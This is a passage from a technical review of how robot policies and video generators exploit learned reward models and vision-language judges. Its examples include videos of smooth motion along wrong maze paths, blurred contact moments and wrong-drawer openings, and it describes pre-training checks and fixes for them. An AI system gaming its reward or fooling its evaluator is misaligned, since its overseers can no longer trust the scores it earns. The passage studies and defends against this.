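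In a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues, human evaluators rather than a simulator supplied the ground truth. According to Liang and Lin's survey, Tian and colleagues found that learned reward models gave too much credit to behaviour that the evaluators rejected as unsafe or only superficially like the task. Rewarding superficial resemblance is the misranking already familiar from SOLE-R1, but rewarding unsafe behaviour is a different problem. A robot that slams a drawer has still closed it, so a model that gives it a high score may be estimating task success correctly. But people also want the robot to be safe, which the instruction doesn't mention. More accurate success labels wouldn't fix this, nor would a simulator that records only the drawer's position.

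### A maze judge and a maze rule

Maze-solving videos are among the few generated videos with an exact ground truth. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a video generator a picture of a maze and had it produce a video of a marker travelling from the start to the goal. They used tracking software to recover the marker's path and compared it with the correct one.

The generator had already learned from demonstration videos. The team then trained it further with GRPO, using different rewards in separate runs. One reward was the verdict of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on whether the video solved the maze. Another was a fixed rule:

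reward = 0.3 × (1 if the whole path is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (share of the path completed before the first mistake) + 0.2 × (how well the maze itself stays unchanged).

The results below are apparently all for regular grid mazes.

| Generator | Whole path correct | Reached the goal | Path completed before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
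| Trained on the model's verdict | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Trained on the rule | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training on the judge's verdict made the generator worse than before. It learned to show the marker moving smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths, and the judge scored these videos highly. One video had visible glitches, but the judge's written analysis reported none and gave it a perfect 1.0. A wrong path through a maze is an ordinary input, so this looks more like misranking than extrapolation.

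The drop from 33.3% to 11.1% doesn't prove exploitation by itself, because a mostly noisy reward could also pull a generator away from what it has learned. The evidence for exploitation is the high scores for wrong paths, which the paper presents as examples, not as a curve of the average score. The result also depends on the ground-truth measure. The generator trained on the verdict did best of the three on one secondary measure, how much longer the path is than necessary.

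The rule includes a term for keeping the maze unchanged because a generator can "solve" a maze by removing a wall in a later frame, but the term's weight may be too small. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on the rule raised the share of exactly correct solutions from 4.2% to 30.6%, while the measure of how well the scene stayed unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but under the rule's weights it lowers the reward by about 0.04, less than the roughly 0.08 added by the additional correct solutions.

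### Videos that avoid the difficult part

Most prompts have no exact answer to check, so developers train generators on general scores for quality and fit to the prompt. One such scorer is VideoAlign, the preference model that Liu, Liu and colleagues trained. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it to train generators that predict how a scene with a robot will develop. They also trained against another learned scorer, UnifiedReward-Flex, and sorted the videos that had scored too well into four patterns.

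| Pattern | What the prompt describes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides a physical defect | Moving two cans to opposite sides of a tray | VideoAlign, visual quality: 0.79 out of 1 |
| Hardly anything moves | Grasping a sofa cushion | UnifiedReward-Flex, fit to prompt: 2.76 out of 5 |
| The background loses its detail | Moving a green object toward a tray in a workshop | VideoAlign, visual quality: 0.80 out of 1 |
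| The motion breaks physical laws | Opening a tissue box with two arms | UnifiedReward-Flex, physics: 3.0 out of 5 |

A hidden defect is a problem of missing evidence. Stillness and empty backgrounds are more likely problems of misranking, where the scorer rates a video that attempts little, and so contains few visible mistakes, above one that attempts the task and makes errors. The impossible motion is also misranking if the scorer rates it above plausible motion.

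Li and colleagues call these cases reward hacking, but the scores stayed within a narrow range during training, so there is no evidence that the generators learned to produce such videos. Some of the cases are also debatable. Scores of 2.76 and 3.0 are near the middle of their scale. The cushion prompt specifies "slight adjustments" with one arm still, so a nearly motionless video is fairly close to what it describes. VideoAlign also gave lower scores on other measures to the videos it rated highly on visual quality, with 0.35 for the cans' fit to the prompt and 0.38 for the motion of the green object. Adding such scores together is risky in practice because good picture quality can then make up for a failed task.

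Li and colleagues replace the single score with a multi-step procedure. A vision-language model first describes the frames without seeing the instruction, so that the desired outcome can't bias the description. It then lists what the instruction requires and checks each requirement against the frames, with help from motion-tracking software. If the evidence shows that the task failed, or if essential content isn't visible, a final gate sets the reward to zero.

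The team tested this on 60 clips that showed failures or that nobody could judge. When the underlying model scored the clips directly, it gave 50 of them a positive reward. Adding every component except the gate reduced this to 48, and adding the gate reduced it to 0. The full procedure also didn't give a zero to any of the 20 clips that showed real progress. These results are encouraging, but the test was weak because the labels were automatic and the team had used the same clips to revise the design. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave positive rewards to all 60 clips, but we can conclude little from this because neither returned a zero for any of the 80 clips.

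Training with the new reward raised three generators' accuracy on a robotics benchmark by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Li and colleagues did not run the same training with VideoAlign for comparison, which they leave to future work. It is therefore unclear how reliable the gated score would remain under long optimization.

### Style drift, and a frozen judge

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) examines longer training by tuning one small video generator against several rewards and tracking the result on VBench-2.0, a benchmark with 18 components. With the learned scorers, training follows the score's gradient back through the video's pixels to update the generator's weights, much as a designer follows a surrogate's gradient to improve a design.

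When the reward was PickScore, a model of people's preferences between generated images, the benchmark result soon dropped far below its starting point. With VideoAlign, the result improved at first and then gradually declined. The table gives the best checkpoint for each reward. Its last column measures how much the generator's videos differ from one another.

| Reward | VBench-2.0 overall | Diversity |
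|---|---|---|
| None (initial generator) | 52.99 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 52.4 |
| Frozen vision-language model | 55.38 | 64.4 |

The tuned videos drifted toward visual styles not specified in the prompts, and tuning against PickScore halved their diversity. The drift was easier to see when tuning on a single prompt. After 100 steps against either scorer, the videos had clearly changed style or become visibly distorted, and they still didn't match the prompt.

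A score that is higher for videos with a certain look, regardless of the prompt, misranks videos. Extrapolation error probably adds to the misranking once the tuned videos no longer resemble any that annotators compared. The published curves show benchmark results but not the reward, so exploitation is an inference here, though a natural one when training directly optimizes the reward.

The paper's alternative, in the table's last row, is to use a vision-language model as it is, without training it on human preferences. For each prompt, the model receives yes-or-no questions about the video's match with the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. For the questions on physics and quality, it also receives a real video with the same caption to use as a reference. Training the video generator then raises the probability that the vision-language model assigns to a stored "yes" and a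 short explanation.

The method needs most of these parts. Using questions about only one of the three topics left the generator slightly below its starting score of 52.99, at 51.8 to 52.5. Without the explanations it scored 53.30, and without the real videos it scored 53.15, hardly distinguishable from the starting score when repeated runs vary by about 0.26.

The frozen model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model whose verdicts ruined the maze generator, so freezing a general-purpose model does not by itself prevent exploitation. The maze judge gave an overall verdict on a task where one wrong turn makes the answer wrong, whereas here the model answered several narrower questions, some of them with a real video for comparison. When the *Diffusion-DRF* experiments reduced the reward to one question, whether the video matches the prompt, the benchmark result again rose and then fell.

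Even the full method collapses after about 3,000 steps. Its best result came at step 1,500 and took roughly three times as much compute as the best VideoAlign run. Sixteen people compared its videos with the initial generator's on 200 prompts. They preferred the tuned videos in 29% of comparisons and the initial ones in 17%, and called the rest ties. They didn't compare the tuned videos with the VideoAlign version's, so the evidence of an advantage over VideoAlign comes from the benchmark, which relies partly on learned evaluators. These results suggest that richer feedback delays over-optimization but doesn't prevent it.

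### Is video easier to exploit than text?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that learned rewards are more vulnerable on video than on text, because video is continuous and has a vast number of dimensions, while text is discrete and easier to verify. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the judge and the rule it compares both scored videos.

Visual rewards may be easier to exploit than text rewards for two reasons. First, a model that judges a text can usually read all of it, but a video judge often receives only a sample of the frames, so errors in the rest can go unpenalized. The frozen judge in *Diffusion-DRF* received 10 of the 49 frames. When it received 2, 4 or 6, training left the generator below its initial benchmark result, at 50.8, 51.5 and 52.2. With 8 frames the result was 54.8, and with 10 it was 55.4. Exploitation of the missing frames would explain this pattern, but fewer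 frames also make the feedback less informative. Second, a video generator can use the score's gradient to adjust individual pixels, while a text changes only by whole words or word fragments.

One objection to the claim is that how easily an answer can be verified seems to depend more on the task than on the medium. Software checked the maze videos as strictly as it could have checked a written list of moves. No comparable check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and text rewards fail too, as in the agreement with users' false beliefs that Shapira and colleagues analysed.

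A video generator can produce any pixels, including a wall that vanishes. A robot has fewer ways to fool a judge because its videos record things that happened, though it can still block or move the camera. A fair test would give equally accurate text and video judges the same tasks and optimize equally hard against both. For now, the claim is plausible for generated video when the judge sees only a few frames, and much less plausible for robot recordings.

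### Signs of exploitation

The place to look for exploitation is among the highest-scoring results, early and late in training.

| Setting | Visible sign | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The score jumps before the deciding event, for example at pick-up | Misranking |
| Robot | The gripper stays beside the target and the score remains high | Misranking |
| Robot | The arm or an object blocks the camera more often than before | Missing evidence |
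| Robot | The robot completes the action on another object, as in the drawer task | Misranking |
| Robot | The task succeeds, but in a way that people find unsafe | The score omits something people want |
| Generator | Videos for unrelated prompts grow alike in style | Misranking, later perhaps extrapolation |
| Generator | Blur or shadow covers the moment of contact | Missing evidence |
| Generator | Movement shrinks or backgrounds empty | Misranking |
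| Generator | Fixed parts of the scene change or vanish | The score gives too little weight to consistency |
| Generator | Smooth, purposeful motion leads to a wrong result | Misranking |

A single clip rarely shows whether a model is exploiting the reward, because some prompts call for stillness and some tasks bring the gripper in front of the camera. Such signs are stronger evidence of exploitation when they become more common as the score rises. If the score stays low and flat while the robot repeats small movements, the reward signal is probably too weak, and a stricter reward model would make things worse.

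When a reward model returns several scores, it helps to plot each one separately, because the total can rise on picture quality alone. When it also returns an explanation, comparing the text with the frames takes a minute and would have exposed the problem with the maze judge. Human review is most needed when the view is blocked, because none of the 27 evaluators tested in Liang and Lin's survey indicates when the view needed to judge the outcome is missing.

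## Testing the reward model before optimizing against it

Most of these signs appear only after training has started, when the policy may already have learned the wrong behavior. In *CriticHack*, the study behind the drawer example, Luo and colleagues found a way to predict one kind of exploitation before training, using only the initial policy's executions. They first measured how serious the problem was.

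### Training a robot to open a drawer

In the drawer task, the upper drawer started partly open. An execution counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed to open the middle drawer far enough and opened the upper one more than 20 mm further. The reward model had no access to the simulator's records of how far each drawer moved.

The initial policy was a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of arm movements. It had learned only from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained it against Robometer in five independent runs. In five control runs, they changed only the reward, which was based on how far the middle drawer actually opened. The control runs helped them tell whether a rise in wrong-object failures came from the reward model or from the task or learning algorithm.

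Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test executions and produced wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 3 to 5 points either way.

| Reward | Runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
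| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Every Robometer run produced more successes and more wrong-object failures. RoboReward-8B, a reward model that grades executions from 1 to 5, had the same effect. So did Robometer's published recipe, which rewards the policy for predicted progress and ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer executions, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

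The success figures somewhat overstate Robometer's performance, because an execution counts as a success even if the robot opens both drawers. Luo and colleagues later added three runs with each of the two main rewards. Over all eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success (5.1 of 10.0 points) came from executions that also opened the upper drawer. In the control runs, such executions accounted for 3.7 of 14.5 points.

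The policies trained on Robometer had moved about as far from the initial policy, in KL divergence, as the control policies had, so a difference in the amount of optimization doesn't explain the result. The 20 mm threshold doesn't explain it either, since any threshold from 5 to 40 mm gave the same pattern. The effect was smaller but still present when training started from another policy, which had already trained against both reward models. After further training on Robometer, 302 of that policy's failures that weren't wrong-object failures had become successes, and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

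The team then ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference of 14.2 points between the last two wrong-object rates has a wide interval, from 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero.

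Success improved in all these experiments, but it fell when Luo and colleagues froze the network and trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences the network started from. In one run against Robometer, wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 8 to 54 of 64 executions, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A falling success rate is at least easy to notice. Exploitation wasn't inevitable in this restricted training, though. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings across two tasks and two reward models.

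### How a good accuracy figure hid the failure

People usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task. The usual measure of separation is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Robometer's AUROC was high against all failures (0.850) but close to chance against wrong-object failures (0.539).

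An exact formula connects the two figures. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures. Then

AUROC(S, F) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N),

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy had 424 failures, 72 of them wrong-object, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

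Something close to that happened with the second initial policy. Across the policy's executions before and during training, Robometer's AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored these failures above successes. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

A separate AUROC for each kind of failure would expose the problem but wouldn't show which failures training will increase. In the five restricted drawer runs against Robometer, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, but 0.80 with the amount by which wrong-object failures outscored the average execution. Five runs are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference agrees with the growth condition derived earlier, in which an outcome becomes more common under weak optimization if its mean score exceeds that of the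 executions it can replace.

### A check in four steps

Luo and colleagues turned that condition into a procedure:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Get the reward model's score for each one.
4. Flag the reward model if the mean score of wrong-object failures exceeds the mean score of the executions they compete with.

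The procedure took 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a training run. A simulator or a person watching the videos can supply the labels. Only ten of the initial policy's 120 real trials were wrong-object failures, but these averaged 0.59 on Robometer's scale, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The check would therefore have flagged Robometer from real video too.

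The hardest part is deciding which behaviors compete with each other. The right comparison is with the overall mean score on the drawer task, and with the mean score of correct stacks on the cube-stacking task described earlier, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. When the team swapped the positions of the target and a nearly red decoy, the initial policy still took about the same share of its stacks from each position, which showed that the two cubes competed.

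Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which of the two similar cubes the robot stacked. The check therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks if the decoy was in that position, and they rose from 20% to 69% of executions. When the two cubes were swapped, training with the same reward model eliminated decoy stacks. Alternating between the nearly red decoy and a blue one during training also eliminated them, even with the decoy in the higher-scoring position. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube so low that the target's position had the higher average score.

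The next table lists all nine studies. The "bar" is the mean score that wrong-object failures had to exceed to trigger a flag. The last column gives the wrong-object rate before and after training.

| Task | Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Bar | Flag | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
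| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favored position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colors | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
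| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than a ground-truth reward did in every flagged study and in none of the others. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. The other two were for the drawer studies with plain Robometer.

This record of nine out of nine is good but narrower than it looks, because the studies share two tasks and three initial policies. It also depended on choosing the right comparison. If the team had used the overall mean for stacking, as it did for the drawer task, the threshold would have been 0.34 with the target in the favored position and 0.30 with two decoy colors, and the check would have wrongly flagged both. Someone applying the check to a new task therefore needs to find out which outcomes the policy trades off against each other,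 for example by swapping the objects and running the policy again.

The check can also miss rare failures. If the initial policy produces some failure once in 1,000 executions, a batch of 512 has a 60% chance of containing no examples of it. The check then can't estimate a mean score for that failure, even though strong optimization could make it common.

### From a flag to an estimate

The check predicts only the direction of change. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty also gives a rough size, as in the earlier table of shares for different values of β. The drawer runs limited the size of each update instead of fixing β, so we have to choose a value, and β = 0.5 gives about the right amount of change. At that value, the table gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures, compared with measured rates of 27% and 25% after training.

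Luo and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using each execution's own score and choosing β so that the average score rose by as much as it had in training. For the eight Robometer runs, this predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The predicted sizes were less reliable for other rewards. For a classifier trained to recognize success, the formula predicted a gain of 33 points, but training achieved 16.

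### Putting the other objects back

Once the check flags a reward model, optimizing less against it doesn't fully solve the problem, because wrong-object failures had already increased at the first checkpoint and kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead removed the credit a policy gets for moving an object the instruction doesn't name.

The simulator stores its state at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. After an execution, the procedure restores each state, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its initial position, and renders a new picture. Robometer then scores the new pictures with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new pictures show that drawer where it started and the arm pulling at nothing. The procedure requires no labels and no change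 to Robometer.

On the initial policy's drawer executions, this re-rendered reward averaged 0.61 for successes, 0.19 for wrong-object failures and about 0.20 for other failures. With β still at 0.5, 1/β is 2, so the formula multiplies each outcome's initial share by the exponential of twice its mean score:

- successes: 0.172 × e^1.22 = 0.583
- wrong-object failures: 0.141 × e^0.38 = 0.206
- other failures: 0.687 × e^0.40 = 1.025

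Dividing by the total, 1.814, gives the calculated rates in the second row below.

| Reward | Successes, calculated | Successes, measured | Wrong-object, calculated | Wrong-object, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 32% | 31% | 11% | 16% |

The calculation captures the difference between the two rewards, but it also predicts that wrong-object failures would fall from 14% to 11%, and training didn't reduce them. The formula doesn't account for new behavior learned in training, and a robot that gets better at pulling one handle may also get better at pulling another. Training on the true drawer opening didn't reduce wrong-object failures either.

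On the drawer task, the repair worked about as well as a ground-truth reward. In stacking, with the decoy in the favored position, it eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on plain Robometer. Their success rates were about the same.

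The team also tested three simpler alternatives. Rendering the final state again without moving anything back still increased wrong-object failures, so the benefit comes from the reset. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm was much worse. The initial policy had moved another drawer more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successful executions, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction also failed, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

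Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore its state, and the method has to know which objects the instruction names. It therefore can't score a robot's real attempts or a generated video directly. It also erases side effects. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer gets the same score as one that misses the glass, because the new pictures show the glass standing. If the robot has to move an obstacle first, putting the obstacle back could produce an impossible scene.

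Labels offer another way to repair the reward. With the second initial policy, the team trained a small classifier to recognize success from 384 labeled drawer executions, some of them from policies that had already trained against a learned reward. Training the policy with this classifier as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave practically the same result. If someone can label a few hundred executions of one task, a narrow classifier may be a better reward than a general-purpose model.

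These results come from two simulated tasks with one to eight runs per reward, and the real-robot test covers only the drawer. The initial policies also failed most of the time and often acted on the wrong object. A policy that succeeds in 80% of attempts has fewer low-scoring failures to convert, so its overall mean score would be higher and the same reward model might pass the check.

### Four contrasts from real robots

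Liang and Lin's survey introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that tests several ways a robot can look successful besides acting on the wrong object. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot, filmed by up to three cameras. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of a task, when a condition it had met no longer held, and whether each camera showed enough to judge the result.

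Four sets of videos separate what deserves credit from something that usually accompanies it.

| Set | Example | A good reward model should |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot makes a wiping motion but the stain remains | Score this below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Constraints | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score this below a correct placement |
| Persistence | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lower its score when the shelf falls |
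| Visibility | The wrist camera faces the drawer front and misses the object going in | Indicate that it can't judge |

The benchmark compared 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. Many were good at comparing whole executions. Within a task, the execution that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The top tenth of executions by Robometer's final score were all fully complete, while a random selection would have been 47% complete.

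The survey also measured *false credit* on 34 failed executions from the first two sets. A failure received false credit if its final score reached the median for completed executions of the same task. The rate was 3% for the reward model Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 72% for VLAC-8B, another reward model.

Robometer's 9% is among the best results, but policies still exploited the model on the drawer task. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark used Robometer's progress output and the drawer study used its success probability. The benchmark's 34 failures, spread over many tasks, also can't show how a model scores the particular failures of one policy. A benchmark like this can rule out a weak reward model, but one that does well still needs the four-step check.

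### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Developers often test progress scores with *frame-order correlation*, also called value-order correlation. They score the frames of a successful execution and compute the correlation between the scores and the frames' times. *RoboValue* (2026), another benchmark for robotic reward models, defines this correlation with ranks, so a score that rises steadily and one that rises in jumps can both get the maximum of 1. The survey uses ordinary linear correlation.

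Either way, the test can't distinguish progress from elapsed time. A scorer that ignores the video and returns the fraction of time elapsed gets a perfect correlation by construction. The survey included such a scorer as a control, and the control beat all the real evaluators on this measure, although it gives every execution the same final score and its score never drops after a setback.

The survey measured sensitivity to setbacks by comparing each evaluator's score from one second to the next with the annotated state of the task. *Precision* is the share of predicted falls that were real, *recall* is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

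| Evaluator | Frame-order correlation | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 |

The problem is somewhat smaller than the low F1 scores suggest. About half of the annotated falls come at the end of a failed attempt, where the labeling rule withdraws credit it gave during the attempt. If an evaluator never gave that credit, its score has no reason to fall, but the test still records a miss.

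Results for specific events are easier to interpret. All the general-purpose models detected drops and failed releases more often than their general tendency to predict declines in progress would explain. They missed most placements at the wrong destination, catching 4% to 35% when they compared two frames at a time and at most 6% when they received the whole video. Robometer was one of the two evaluators that responded most clearly to wrong placements, but no specialized model caught more than half. A dropped object is recognizable as a setback on its own, but placing an object at the wrong destination or opening the wrong drawer looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

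*RoboValue* tests for the clock shortcut in another way, by reversing the order of the recorded states while playback time continues. A model that scores by elapsed time will keep raising its score when it should fall. The test takes little extra work because it reuses successful recordings. However, the survey's point about reversed training videos also applies here: real setbacks happen forward in time. A model could pass by recognizing backward motion and still miss a falling shelf.

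### When the camera misses the outcome

Of the 1,117 videos in the benchmark, 374 give only partial evidence of the outcome and 28 give too little to judge the task. Replacing a video that shows enough to judge the task with a worse view of the same execution made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate about the direction of progress.

None of the 27 evaluators could indicate that the necessary view was missing. On 22 views with no evidence of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still indicated progress in 55% to 99% of comparisons between two frames. This is partly because the survey's instructions required the models to choose "closer" or "further" even when the evidence was ambiguous. The evaluators had no way to abstain as configured, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose model would fail to identify a blocked view if prompted to.

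When the same models received the whole video and could repeat a score, their scores stayed almost constant on these views. That is safer than reporting progress, but a flat score could also mean that the robot has stalled. In one successful execution, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't capture the object entering the drawer. A policy trained on the wrist view would get almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

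The survey compared one camera view with three on five reward models that have a separate input for each camera. All five did better with a poor main view and two others than with one sufficient view alone, but their judgments still changed depending on which camera was the main one.

### What to test before training

The test should use the initial policy's own executions, with the same cameras, frames and query wording that training will use, because these details can change the result considerably. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, it caught 36% of falls, and about a third of the falls it reported were real. When it was given the whole video, it caught 24% of falls, and 74% of those it reported were real.

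Labels on the executions should distinguish the kinds of failure that matter, since a plain success label would have hidden the drawer problem. They should cover wrong objects as well as the unsafe and careless behavior that reward models overrated in Tian, Wu and Bajcsy's *Position* (2026). The test should compare the mean score for each kind of failure with the mean score for the executions that failure could replace.

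Watching the highest-scoring executions also helps, because strong optimization and best-of-*N* selection favor them. Among 20,992 drawer executions from the second initial policy and the policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures, which anyone watching those 16 videos would have noticed.

Researchers have to stage failures that the initial policy rarely produces. A person can place the object in the wrong container, undo a finished task, make the right motion without touching anything, or block the camera at the decisive moment. Wan and colleagues list three ways researchers validate an evaluator: checking its agreement with human labels, measuring the quality of the policy it trains, and searching for inputs it scores wrongly. Staging failures is a small, manual version of that search, and researchers can do it before any policy has trained.

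Changing the instruction tests a reward model without requiring new executions. When Luo and colleagues rescored their drawer videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to about 0.01. Liang and colleagues had included mismatched instructions from different tasks when they trained Robometer. But when the instruction named the top drawer, executions that opened the middle one still scored higher on average than correct ones (0.75 versus 0.60), so this comparison alone would have exposed the problem.

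Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning tests for the opposite problem, a score that changes when it should stay the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applied this test to vision-language reward models. On more than half of the benchmark, some general-purpose models scored the same execution as both a failure and a success when the wording shifted between describing the action and describing the goal. Among models with similar average error, those that gave contradictory scores more often also chose worse executions in best-of-*N* selection.

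If the reward model estimates progress over time, the test should include a baseline that scores only elapsed time, along with some recordings of real setbacks. If a simulator is available, a control run that trains the policy on the ground-truth reward shows whether it can learn the task at all. Without that control, a poor result against the reward model is hard to interpret.

Luo and colleagues tested their check only on robots, but the growth condition also applies to a video generator trained under a KL penalty. A developer could sample videos from the initial generator, label those that are nearly still or that blur the moment of contact, and compare each group's mean score with the average for all the samples. The comparison should use videos for the same prompt, because a generator can't replace a video for one prompt with a video for another.

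## Adding failures and near-misses to the training videos

If the check flags a reward model, developers can retrain it on examples of the failures it overrates. They can get these examples in several ways, many without new recordings, but each way covers different errors.

### What successful demonstrations leave open

As a robot carries a cup to a plate, the cup gets closer to the plate. The arm also leaves its starting position, the gripper closes, and the scene comes to look more like the end of other demonstrations. A network can use any of these cues to fit frame-order labels. Successful demonstrations can't show which cue matters, because the cues all change together.

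Mistakes also have no natural place on a scale built from successful attempts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward* that a spilled liquid matches no stage of a successful attempt, and that a frame can look like a late stage even when the movement leading to it was wrong.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of adding other examples when they developed Robometer. They trained three versions and tested them offline on recordings from three institutions that had contributed no training data. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

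| Training data | Frame-order correlation | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Mean score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Among pairs without ties, the first version ordered about 66% correctly and the last about 82%. The frame-order correlation hardly changed. In a smaller version of the experiment, policies trained against the models on two simulated tasks learned fastest with the model whose training videos included failures.

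The table lists the main sources of negative examples, meaning examples with a low or falling label.

| Source | What it teaches | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed video | Undoing progress should lower the score | Drops, spills and other setbacks that only happen forward in time |
| Shortened video | An unfinished attempt is not a success | Attempts that finish in the wrong way |
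| Random deviations in simulation | Being near the goal differs from reaching it | Purposeful mistakes, such as neatly placing the wrong object |
| Same video, different instruction | The score must depend on the instruction | Slips, missed grasps and other physical failures |
| Comparison of two attempts | Which attempt is better | When the worse attempt went wrong |
| Edited images | The particular failures that someone chose to draw | Realistic motion and contact |
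| Recorded failures | Errors that robots really make | Failures of other robots and later policies |

### Reversed videos and simulated deviations

Robometer and SOLE-R1 both learned from reversed video. To make an example for SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues replaced part of a successful recording with the preceding frames in reverse order and kept each frame's original progress label. This works on any recording of a success. But every frame comes from a successful attempt, so these examples never show a tipped cup or a gripper closed on nothing.

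In simulation, they could create new situations. They interrupted a successful execution at chosen moments and had the robot take random actions. The execution then either stopped or returned to a later point on the successful path. Since the simulator records every position, they could label progress from the distance

(1 − β) × (gripper to object) + β × (object to goal),

with β set for each task. Progress is higher when this distance is smaller, so it falls as soon as the robot drifts off, however advanced the frame looks. The first term gives some credit for merely approaching the object, which may be one reason SOLE-R1 still gives moderate scores to a gripper waiting beside a handle. Together, the real and simulated recordings came to 41,000 videos, from which the team generated 1.2 million short written explanations of what had changed and how far the task had progressed.

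To test whether the simulated failures mattered, Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of the reward model without them, but with the reversed videos, and repeated the reinforcement-learning experiments. Exploitation increased substantially. Policies learned to hover near the target, line objects up without completing the task, or hide the failure from the camera. This is the most direct evidence that negative examples reduce exploitation, because the experiment optimized policies against the reward model and changed only its training data. It also shows that reversed videos alone weren't enough to prevent exploitation.

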